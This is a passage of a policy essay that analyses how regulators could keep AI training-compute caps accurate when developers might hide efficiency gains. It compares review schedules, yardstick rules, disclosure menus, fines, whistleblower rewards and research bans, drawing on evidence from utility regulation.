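The regulator may still prefer the full offset. Under that rule, a developer that hides the fourfold gain for a year has two extra doublings of effective compute for that year, and then the regulator takes both back. Under partial pass-through with a φ of 0.5, a developer that discloses the gain keeps one extra doubling permanently. The developer's total benefit is the same under both rules after two years, and larger under partial pass-through after that. If detection takes three years, partial pass-through gives the developer a smaller total benefit for the first six years.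 Partial pass-through therefore makes most sense for gains that are hard to detect, which are mostly small ones.

This suggests using a φ of 0.5 for gains below, say, 1.5-fold and a full offset for anything larger. But a developer could then report a fourfold gain as four gains of 1.41-fold. The regulator could prevent this only by adding up each developer's reports over several years and fully offsetting the total once it passed the threshold. A developer close to the threshold would again have a strong reason not to report further gains.

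### Waiting until the next review

The regulator could instead revise the cap only every few years and let developers keep the whole efficiency gain until the next revision. Developers might then have less reason to hide their gains, since disclosure would not lower the cap immediately.

Suppose reviews take place every four years and a developer can hide a fourfold gain for one year. If it finds the gain in the first three years of a cycle, the regulator will know about it by the next review anyway, so hiding it is worth nothing. If it finds the gain in the fourth year, it can hide it until the review has passed and keep the higher cap for another four years, which is worth $8 billion. Averaged over the cycle, hiding is worth $2 billion, the same as when the regulator revises the cap as soon as it learns of a gain.

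Infrequent reviews therefore concentrate the incentive to hide gains in the period just before each review, without weakening it on average. They also make the cap less accurate. If efficiency tripled every year, effective compute would be 81 times the intended level by the end of a four-year cycle.

### What utilities did around reviews

Many governments regulate electricity, gas and water companies in roughly this way. The regulator limits the price a company may charge for several years, and the company keeps as profit whatever it saves by cutting costs during that time. At the next review, the regulator looks at costs again and sets a new price, so a company that looks expensive to run at that point can hope for a higher one.

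Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, studied Chilean electricity distributors under such a system. Reported costs fell relative to revenue after Chile introduced price caps, so companies had an incentive to become more efficient. But from 1989 onwards, costs followed a four-year pattern, falling strongly at first and then rising again around the time of the regulator's review. Di Tella and Dyck suggest that the companies may have been behaving strategically.

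Share prices support this interpretation. Di Tella and Dyck forecast each company's costs without considering the review calendar, then examined how its shares moved when it announced its actual costs. Costs above the forecast usually lowered the return on the shares, but raised it during reviews. Investors apparently expected the regulator to allow higher prices in response to high costs. These effects shrank over time.

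Investors may therefore not always want an AI developer to look efficient. If they understand how the cap works, they could prefer that it stay silent just before a review, and advertising a gain could then hurt the developer. The Chilean evidence does not show how much of the rise in costs was real spending and how much was accounting. An AI developer could more easily keep the real gain and change only what it reported.

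More frequent reviews may help. Casarin (2014), in *Productivity throughout regulatory cycles in gas utilities*, found less strategic cost cutting when reviews were frequent. That makes sense for companies that can postpone an improvement for only a few weeks or months. If an AI developer delays announcing a fourfold gain until just after a review, it earns $8 billion when reviews are four years apart but only $2 billion when they are annual. Frequent reviews do less to deter a developer that can hide the gain for years, through several reviews.

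Reviews also take time. Chile still sets electricity distribution charges for four years at a time. In January 2026, more than a year into the period that began in November 2024, the national energy commission (CNE) withdrew its preliminary calculation and approved a new version (*Resolución Exenta N°58*, 2026). If AI efficiency tripled each year, the figures used in a review that slow would be out of date by more than a factor of three.

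### Basing each developer's cap on the others

In the rules discussed so far, a developer's cap depends on its own disclosures or on nobody's. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed regulating a local monopoly by using the costs of identical companies elsewhere. If a water company's price depends only on what other water companies spend, cutting its own costs does not lower its price. The company keeps the savings, so it has no reason to look inefficient. The regulator can adjust for observable differences, such as territory size. Shleifer compares the scheme to Medicare, the American public health insurer, which pays hospitals a set amount for each type of diagnosis.

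Under a compute cap, the regulator would divide each developer's limit by the efficiency of the others. In the earlier example, the leader has a threefold gain and its rival uses the baseline method. If the leader discloses the gain, its own cap stays at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which gives it 27 × 10^24 of effective compute, while the rival's cap and effective compute both fall to 3 × 10^24. The leader would gladly disclose its gain and might even exaggerate it. By claiming a sixfold gain, it could cut its rival's cap to 1.5 × 10^24, so the regulator would have to check for overstatement.

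This problem does not arise between Shleifer's utilities, because they serve separate areas and do not benefit from each other's lower prices. *Regulating Oligopolistic Competition* (Yang and Zentefis, 2023) shows that yardstick caps can also be part of the best policy for firms that compete. In this scheme, the regulator caps each firm's price based on its competitors' posted prices, and also uses taxes and subsidies. Unlike a posted price, the efficiency of a training method is not visible to everyone.

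The yardstick rule also treats the less efficient developer worse. The leader has three times as much effective compute as the regulator intended, and keeps the excess until the rival catches up. A government whose developers lagged would probably not sign a treaty that gave them the lower limit.

### When developers agree to stay silent

Suppose both developers have found the threefold gain and neither has disclosed it. Each has 27 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. If one discloses, it keeps that amount while the second falls to 9 × 10^24. The second can retaliate by having its own gain recognised, which brings the first down to 9 × 10^24 too. Each is tempted to disclose first, but both do better if they stay silent and expect the other to do the same.

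*Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2003) tested in the laboratory how well firms maintain such silence. Pairs of participants ran firms in separate markets and repeatedly chose their costs. High costs brought a firm a private benefit, because keeping costs down takes effort. Each firm's price limit equalled the other firm's cost in one version of the experiment, and the average of the two firms' costs in the other.

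| | Limit based on the other firm | Limit based on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost without collusion | 4 | 13.1 |
| Each firm's payoff without collusion | 144 | 353 |
| Each firm's payoff if both collude | 400 | 400 |
| Payoff for breaking the agreement once | 544 | 441 |

In theory, the limit based only on the other firm is better, because it leads both firms to choose the most efficient cost. But it leaves them so little profit that each gains 256 per round by colluding, compared with 47 under the average rule. In the experiment, participants colluded perfectly more often under this rule, and total welfare was lower. Potters and colleagues report that the Dutch energy regulator had acknowledged that suppliers as a group still had reasons to manipulate such a system.

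More developers would not necessarily solve the problem. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) found that, when all firms face the same limit, a larger number of similar firms may make collusion easier, and the effect was stronger in its experiment than in its theory. Differences in size should make collusion harder, which is somewhat reassuring because AI developers vary widely in size. But comparisons also become less useful when firms differ greatly, and if only one developer is at the frontier, the regulator has nobody to compare it with.

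Faure-Grimaud and Reiche offer a stronger version of the yardstick that works even if the regulator can't promise to ignore what it learns. A firm that claims to be inefficient receives a bonus if the other firm claims the same, and pays a penalty if the other says it is efficient. Because the firms' costs tend to be similar, a firm that lies about being inefficient is more likely to pay the penalty than an honest one.

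For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that two developers are in the same position, either both with a fourfold gain or both without it. The bonus is $2 billion and the penalty is $8 billion. A developer that has no gain and says so receives the bonus four times out of five and pays the penalty once, so on average it breaks even. A developer that hides a gain while the other reports honestly expects to lose $6 billion, which cancels the value of hiding it for three years. If the chance of being in the same position were only 60%, the bonus would have to be $12 billion and the penalty $18 billion. Few challengers could pay that penalty for having fallen behind. The test would also still fail if both developers lied.

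### Measuring efficiency without the developer's help

A regulator could also base cuts on evidence that no capped developer controls. It could measure the efficiency of models whose weights and methods are public, run its own training experiments, or ask independent experts how far the field has progressed. A developer could then announce the size of a secret gain without lowering the cap, provided the regulator ignored the announcement.

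If the cap followed public models, it would lag the best private methods. Suppose efficiency triples each year and public methods are a year behind. Closed developers would have three times the intended effective compute, but the excess would not grow. The regulator could offset this by starting with a cap three times lower, but that would restrict developers that had only the public methods more than intended. Publishing a new method would still lower the cap, so the rule would leave Meta free to advertise its tenfold claim but penalise DeepSeek for explaining how its training works.

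The regulator could check a published method by running experiments, often at little cost. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost around $40 at MIRI's rough price, though the researchers' time would cost far more.

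These tests are becoming more expensive. Barnett found that among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical one would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would cost about a million dollars. Confirming that a method works at full scale can take much more compute than the original experiments did.

The regulator would also need to know which methods to test. Barnett's list leaves out innovations that closed developers kept to themselves, improvements made after pre-training, and the failed experiments that came before each success. A regulator relying on public evidence would miss the same things, along with gains from private data and small gains that developers combine without describing them.

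Experts might know about some of these gains, but the best-informed work for the developers or have promised to keep their former employers' secrets. Outside experts would have to rely largely on published work, and their estimates of yearly progress already differ twentyfold. The regulator could give them access to closed models for testing, but developers that wanted to keep the cap from being lowered could withhold their best models.

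Chile's electricity regulator tried to avoid depending on companies' own figures by setting prices according to what a hypothetical efficient company would spend. Bustos and Galetovic (2004) examined this approach in *Monopoly Regulation, Chilean Style*. The Spanish version, *Regulación por empresa eficiente*, argues that a regulator cannot set prices without information that only the real company has. Bustos and Galetovic thought ordinary price caps would need such information too, and recommended improving Chile's procedures instead of replacing the system. Their argument may explain why Di Tella and Dyck found that reported costs still mattered at reviews.

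### Comparing the rules

The table compares how each rule would probably affect hiding, accuracy and research. The judgements come from the worked examples and the evidence from utilities, since no regulator has tried any of these rules on AI training.

| Rule | Reason to hide | Accuracy of the cap | Pace of efficiency research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratcheted cap with full offset | Strong | Good for gains the regulator knows about, poor for hidden ones | Slower, because the cap soon removes the extra capability |
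| Fixed schedule | None if developers believe it | Depends entirely on the forecast | Faster, because developers keep the whole gain |
| Half pass-through | Half as strong | Effective compute rises even if everyone is honest | Between the first two |
| Review every four years | The same on average, but strongest before a review | Good after a review, then worse each year | Faster than under immediate cuts |
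| Yardstick | Weak for one developer, strong for a colluding group | Good if developers are similar, too lenient for a leader | Faster, especially for a leader |
| Independent measurement | Weak for the size of a gain, strong for the method | Misses private gains | Faster inside companies, but methods spread more slowly |

A regulator could combine two of these rules by fixing the schedule for two years at a time and using independent measurements to choose the next one. If it expected threefold gains a year and found tenfold ones, it could make the cap fall tenfold a year from then on. But this would only stop the error from growing, and effective compute would stay 11 times too high. Correcting that would require an immediate 11-fold cut. Developers that expected such a cut would have good reason to stop publishing their methods before the next round of measurements.

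## Can rewards, audits and penalties make developers report their gains?

A regulator that wants to keep adjusting the cap in response to disclosures could instead increase what a developer gains by reporting or loses by staying silent. By the break-even rule, hiding a fourfold efficiency gain for a year is worth $2 billion to the developer, so rewards, publicity and the risk of punishment would together have to outweigh that amount.

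### Telling only the regulator

Developers might report gains more willingly if the regulator kept their methods secret. The regulator would then learn how large a gain was without rivals learning how to copy it.

The EU already collects some of the necessary information this way. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to record each model's training compute to at least two significant figures, along with the chip time, total number of parameters and amount of training data. The EU's AI Office can request any of this, but must give a legal basis and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities can learn only the order of magnitude of the training compute, and businesses that build products on the model don't receive the figure at all. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential and protect the records from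 cyberattacks.

These records would not be enough to run a ratcheted cap. Runs of 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP could both appear as 10^24 in a national authority's copy, which would hide a threefold gain. The AI Office would see the difference, but the form has no field for how much compute a baseline method would have needed. It also has a field for a model's total parameters but not for the number active for each token. The usual rule of thumb, applied to DeepSeek-V3's total, gives about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high, so the AI Office would need more detail to check the reported compute.

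The regulator also can't keep the cap itself confidential. If the limit fell from 9 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, every developer would know that somebody had found a threefold gain. The regulator could combine several gains in one yearly revision, but with only a few leading developers, rivals might still guess who had found them.

Leaks are a more serious risk. Scher and colleagues list the possible leak of sensitive information during verification as a drawback of their draft agreement. Scher adds that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect. An agency that held every leading developer's methods would be an obvious target for spies. It could reduce the risk by testing each method at the developer's premises and taking away only the measured gain. Scher suggests a similar arrangement for code, with an AI system that reads it and reports to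 inspectors only whether it breaks the rules. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the system had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Even perfect secrecy would leave the main incentive to hide in place, because the developer's own report would still lower its cap.

### Rewarding the first report

The regulator could let the first developer to report a gain keep the old cap for a while. Suppose again that ten developers have secretly found the same threefold gain, so each has 27 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute under a cap of 9 × 10^24. If one reports the gain, the regulator lowers the cap to 3 × 10^24 for the other nine, and their effective compute falls to 9 × 10^24. The first keeps 27 × 10^24 for another year. Each developer would want to report before the others, which makes it harder for them all to stay silent.

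The reward works less well if only one developer has the gain. That developer would keep 27 × 10^24 while nine honest rivals fell from 9 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^24. It might also exaggerate the gain to lower their cap further, so the regulator would have to test the method before acting.

The extra allowance would also have to last almost as long as the developer could have hidden the gain. If it could hide a fourfold gain for three years, hiding it would be worth $6 billion. If publicity were worth $1 billion, the developer would need to keep the old cap for two and a half years to break even. A developer could also hide the gain for most of the three years and then claim the reward. To prevent this, the regulator could count the allowance from the day the developer first used the method. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed record of a company's code, which inspectors could use to check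 that date.

Cash rewards would avoid the extra compute, but they would be expensive. If ten developers each reported a different fourfold gain every year, rewards of $2 billion each would cost $20 billion a year.

### A menu that makes honesty pay

Some regulators offer companies a choice of contracts, designed so that each company does best by choosing the one that matches its private information. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, used such a menu, called the information quality incentive, to get honest spending forecasts from electricity networks.

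Each network forecast its spending, and Ofgem made its own estimate. A network with a low forecast kept a larger share of any savings but bore a larger share of any overspending. It also received an upfront payment, while a network with a high forecast paid a penalty. The table uses terms from *British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 ruling by the UK competition authority. Ofgem's estimate is 100, and the last three rows show the network's total reward or loss.

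| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending allowance | 100 | 102.5 | 105 |
| Share of savings or overspending | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Upfront payment | +1.7 | +0.1 | −1.8 |
| Result if it spends 100 | **+1.7** | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| Result if it spends 110 | −4.3 | **−4.1** | −4.3 |
| Result if it spends 120 | −10.3 | −9.6 | **−9.3** |

A network does best by forecasting what it expects to spend, whether that is 100 or 120. Whatever it forecasts, it also does better by spending less. Without the upfront payment, a network expecting to spend 100 would instead gain most by forecasting 130, the highest figure in the ruling's example.

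The results were disappointing. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) reports that companies had systematically forecast higher spending than they now expected, by as much as 23% in one group. Ofgem accepted that some of the difference might be genuine savings, but suspected that companies had also inflated their forecasts.

One possible reason is that companies gained too little from forecasting honestly. In Ofgem's example for gas networks, a company that spent £85 million received only £0.3 million more if it had forecast that amount than if it had forecast £105 million. Companies could also hope to influence Ofgem's own estimate, which it derived partly by comparing their submissions. If they all inflated their forecasts, the estimate could rise, and the menu would not prevent this. According to Oxera (2020), an economics consultancy, Ofgem later proposed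 replacing this approach for electricity networks with incentive rates that depended on its confidence in the costs, plus a separate reward for ambitious plans.

Companies must also trust the regulator to keep to the menu. After the electricity networks had submitted their plans, Ofgem made the terms more generous, which cost consumers about £290 million. British Gas appealed, arguing that the change couldn't improve forecasts already submitted and would lead networks to expect leniency in future. Ofgem replied that without the change, its other adjustments would have left no network with a reward, which would have discouraged good forecasts next time. An AI developer would face a greater risk because it can't take back information about a gain if the regulator later changes the reward.

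A menu for a compute cap could pay a developer for each doubling of efficiency it reported, to make up for the resulting cut in its compute limit, and later charge it for any difference between its report and the regulator's measurement. The scheme could still work if the measurement had random errors, because a developer that didn't know which way the test would err could still do best by reporting its honest estimate. But a developer could make its gain look smaller by withholding its best model or improving its demonstration of the baseline method. Ofgem could check forecasts against what networks eventually spent, whereas a cap regulator would never see the true gain directly.

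### Would rewards speed up the research?

Rewards for reporting also make efficiency gains more valuable, so developers would search harder for them. That could defeat the purpose of a rule meant to limit capability.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose rewards partly to encourage efficiency. Companies would receive allowances for running AI models, and efficient companies could earn money by selling those they didn't need. The benchmark for free allowances would tighten as the industry improved. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their mathematical model use fewer FLOP when they can sell unused allowances. But they want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete, and they leave training uncapped because they fear a cap would harm research. Under a training cap, developers that used fewer FLOP would not necessarily produce less capable models.

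Rewarding developers for reporting their gains might be worthwhile even if it speeds up research. Suppose rewards raise the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to fourfold, but developers report every gain and keep its benefit for only a year. Effective compute would stay at about four times the intended level. If developers instead hid threefold gains for three years, effective compute would reach 27 times that level.

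The disadvantage is that the cap would have to fall from 9 × 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in three years, a 64-fold reduction instead of a 27-fold one. Sixteen H100 chips could complete a run at that lower cap in about 14 weeks, compared with 33 weeks if the cap fell only 27-fold. Rewards would therefore mean that a small, unmonitored group of chips could train a dangerous model sooner. The regulator could limit this effect by paying people who expose hidden gains instead of the developers that find them.

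### How large a fine would have to be

Leaving rewards aside, a developer profits from hiding an efficiency gain if hiding it is worth more than the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If hiding the gain is worth $2 billion and the chance of detection is 20%, the fine must exceed $10 billion to deter the developer. At a 5% chance it must exceed $40 billion, and at 50% it must exceed $4 billion.

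A $10 billion fine would be about 15% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, and roughly ten times what the European Commission fined the carmakers in the diesel case. It would also be large by the standards of American securities law. Scher reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers receive 10 to 30% of the money collected, so the cases behind those awards probably brought in between $7 billion and $20 billion altogether. The fine required for a single hidden gain could be comparable to that combined total.

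Many challengers couldn't pay such a fine, and a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has less reason to fear a larger one. The regulator could also reduce an offender's future compute allowance or hold its executives personally responsible. The penalty should grow with the size of the gain and the time it stayed hidden. Otherwise, a developer already facing the maximum fine would lose nothing more by hiding the next gain.

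Large fines also endanger honest developers, because capability tests can falsely indicate a gain. If an honest developer had a 5% chance of a wrongful $10 billion fine, its expected loss would be $500 million. To avoid that risk, it might report gains it didn't have, and the cap would fall too far. Test results alone are therefore a poor basis for such a fine.

A reward would reduce the fine needed. With a $1 billion reward and the same 20% chance of detection, a fine of just over $5 billion would be enough. Better detection would also reduce the fine needed, and the most convincing evidence would probably come from inside the company.

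### Getting staff to report

The SEC's programme is the usual model for paying whistleblowers. According to the SEC's *FY25 Annual Whistleblower Report*, awards must total 10 to 30% of the money collected in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million. Under the same rule, a whistleblower would receive $1 billion to $3 billion from a $10 billion fine, probably enough to compete with shares in a successful AI company.

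Typical payments are much smaller. The SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, an average of about $1.25 million. The total was $255 million the year before and $600 million in 2023, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. A potential informant can't count on a large payment and may have to give up a career to seek one. Scher recommends anonymity and protection from retaliation, and suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum would matter most where a government was helping to hide the gain.

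The chance of a report also depends on how many people know about the gain. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10% with five people, 33% with 20 and 87% with 100. A developer could tell fewer people, but then fewer of its researchers could improve the method or notice mistakes in it. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know, which would make whistleblowing less reliable.

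Several of Scher's 28 measures for verifying a research ban could also help check whether developers report their gains. Full-time auditors could work inside each company, as American inspectors have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. They could compare a developer's reports with its experiments and internal plans, and would know which employees to question. But they would also learn valuable secrets, and might not recognise a gain hidden in a few lines of code. Requiring companies to keep records and hand them over on request would be easier to accept, but Scher considers such records weaker evidence.

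Companies could also submit regular statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions. Scher takes the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires American chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify financial reports, with possible criminal penalties for false statements. Under a ratcheted cap, employees could certify that they knew of no unreported gain above, say, 10%. An employee who might have stayed silent about a gain would have to lie in writing to hide it. Scher says such statements would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Managers could, for example, choose signatories who knew nothing about the gain.

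Leniency for the first company to confess works best when several companies share a secret, as when Daimler escaped a fine in the German carmakers' case. Suppose two developers are hiding the same gain and each faces a $10 billion fine if the other confesses. If one thinks there is a 25% chance that the other will confess, its expected fine for staying silent is $2.5 billion, more than the $2 billion it gains by hiding. Leniency could also break up an agreement between developers to stay silent.

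A developer that alone knows about a gain has no accomplice who might report it. It might plan to use the method for years and confess just before the regulator found out. Leniency should therefore waive the fine but still take away the benefit of concealment. For example, a developer that had exceeded the intended effective compute for two years could face a lower cap than its rivals for the next two.

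### The same figure for investors and the regulator

A developer might tell investors that a new method cuts compute tenfold while reporting only a twofold gain to the regulator. The regulator could forbid this by requiring the two statements to agree. Any efficiency figure a developer gave to investors, lenders or recruits would count as a report, and the developer would have to file it with the comparison and tests that support it.

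Under this rule, Meta could not have announced its tenfold gain and then reported a smaller one to the regulator without explaining the difference. Pressure from investors made companies seeking import protection understate their profits less, and the rule would use the same pressure on AI developers. A listed developer that lied to both investors and the regulator could be punished under securities law as well as under the cap.

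A developer could honestly give investors and the regulator different figures if it used Llama 4 Maverick as the baseline for investors and a better model for the regulator. The regulator would need to set a standard baseline or require the developer to reconcile the two figures. The rule would also have to cover private presentations, because a rule limited to public filings would encourage developers to give investors their best figures privately.

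Many developers would probably respond by giving no efficiency figures to anyone. Investors could still judge them by their test results and revenue, as they largely do now. The rule would therefore stop developers from giving different figures to different audiences, but would do little to make them disclose any. It would work better alongside a requirement to report every significant gain.

### Banning the research instead

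MIRI's draft agreement would also restrict research into more efficient AI, so developers would have fewer gains to hide. *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban on publishing new algorithms would stop almost every company and "perhaps 99.9 percent of people". Scher more cautiously guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, and calls the estimate speculative.

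Even his higher figure could slow progress sharply. If the yearly number of efficiency doublings fell in proportion to effort, a threefold gain each year would become a gain of about 12%. After three years under an unchanged cap, effective compute would be only 1.4 times its starting level, instead of 27 times. The remaining researchers might concentrate on the best ideas, however. If a tenth of the effort still produced a third of the progress, effective compute would roughly triple in three years. That is still far less than developers could achieve by researching legally and hiding all their gains.

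However, the ban would make honest reporting less likely, because a new gain would be evidence of an offence. Its discoverer would risk prosecution as well as a lower cap. The draft does not specify punishments, but Scher thinks they could include prison. Even a whistleblower might hesitate if they had taken part in the research.

Developers might be more open just before the agreement took effect. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on the approved list, so a developer with a secret method would want to declare it, unless it expected to lose more from a lower starting threshold than it would gain from using the method. Once the list was complete, a developer would have little to gain by declaring anything new.

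The agreement could preserve some honest reporting by protecting people who discover a gain accidentally during permitted work. Scher proposes that researchers register their plans in advance, mainly to prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. The agreement could then grant immunity to researchers who had registered a project and promptly reported an unexpected gain. But some researchers might design permitted projects in the hope of making a forbidden discovery.

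Enforcement would still be difficult because much useful research needs only a few chips, and no law can stop people from thinking about algorithms in private. Inspectors could review the code for large training runs, but only on chips they knew about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves. He warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.
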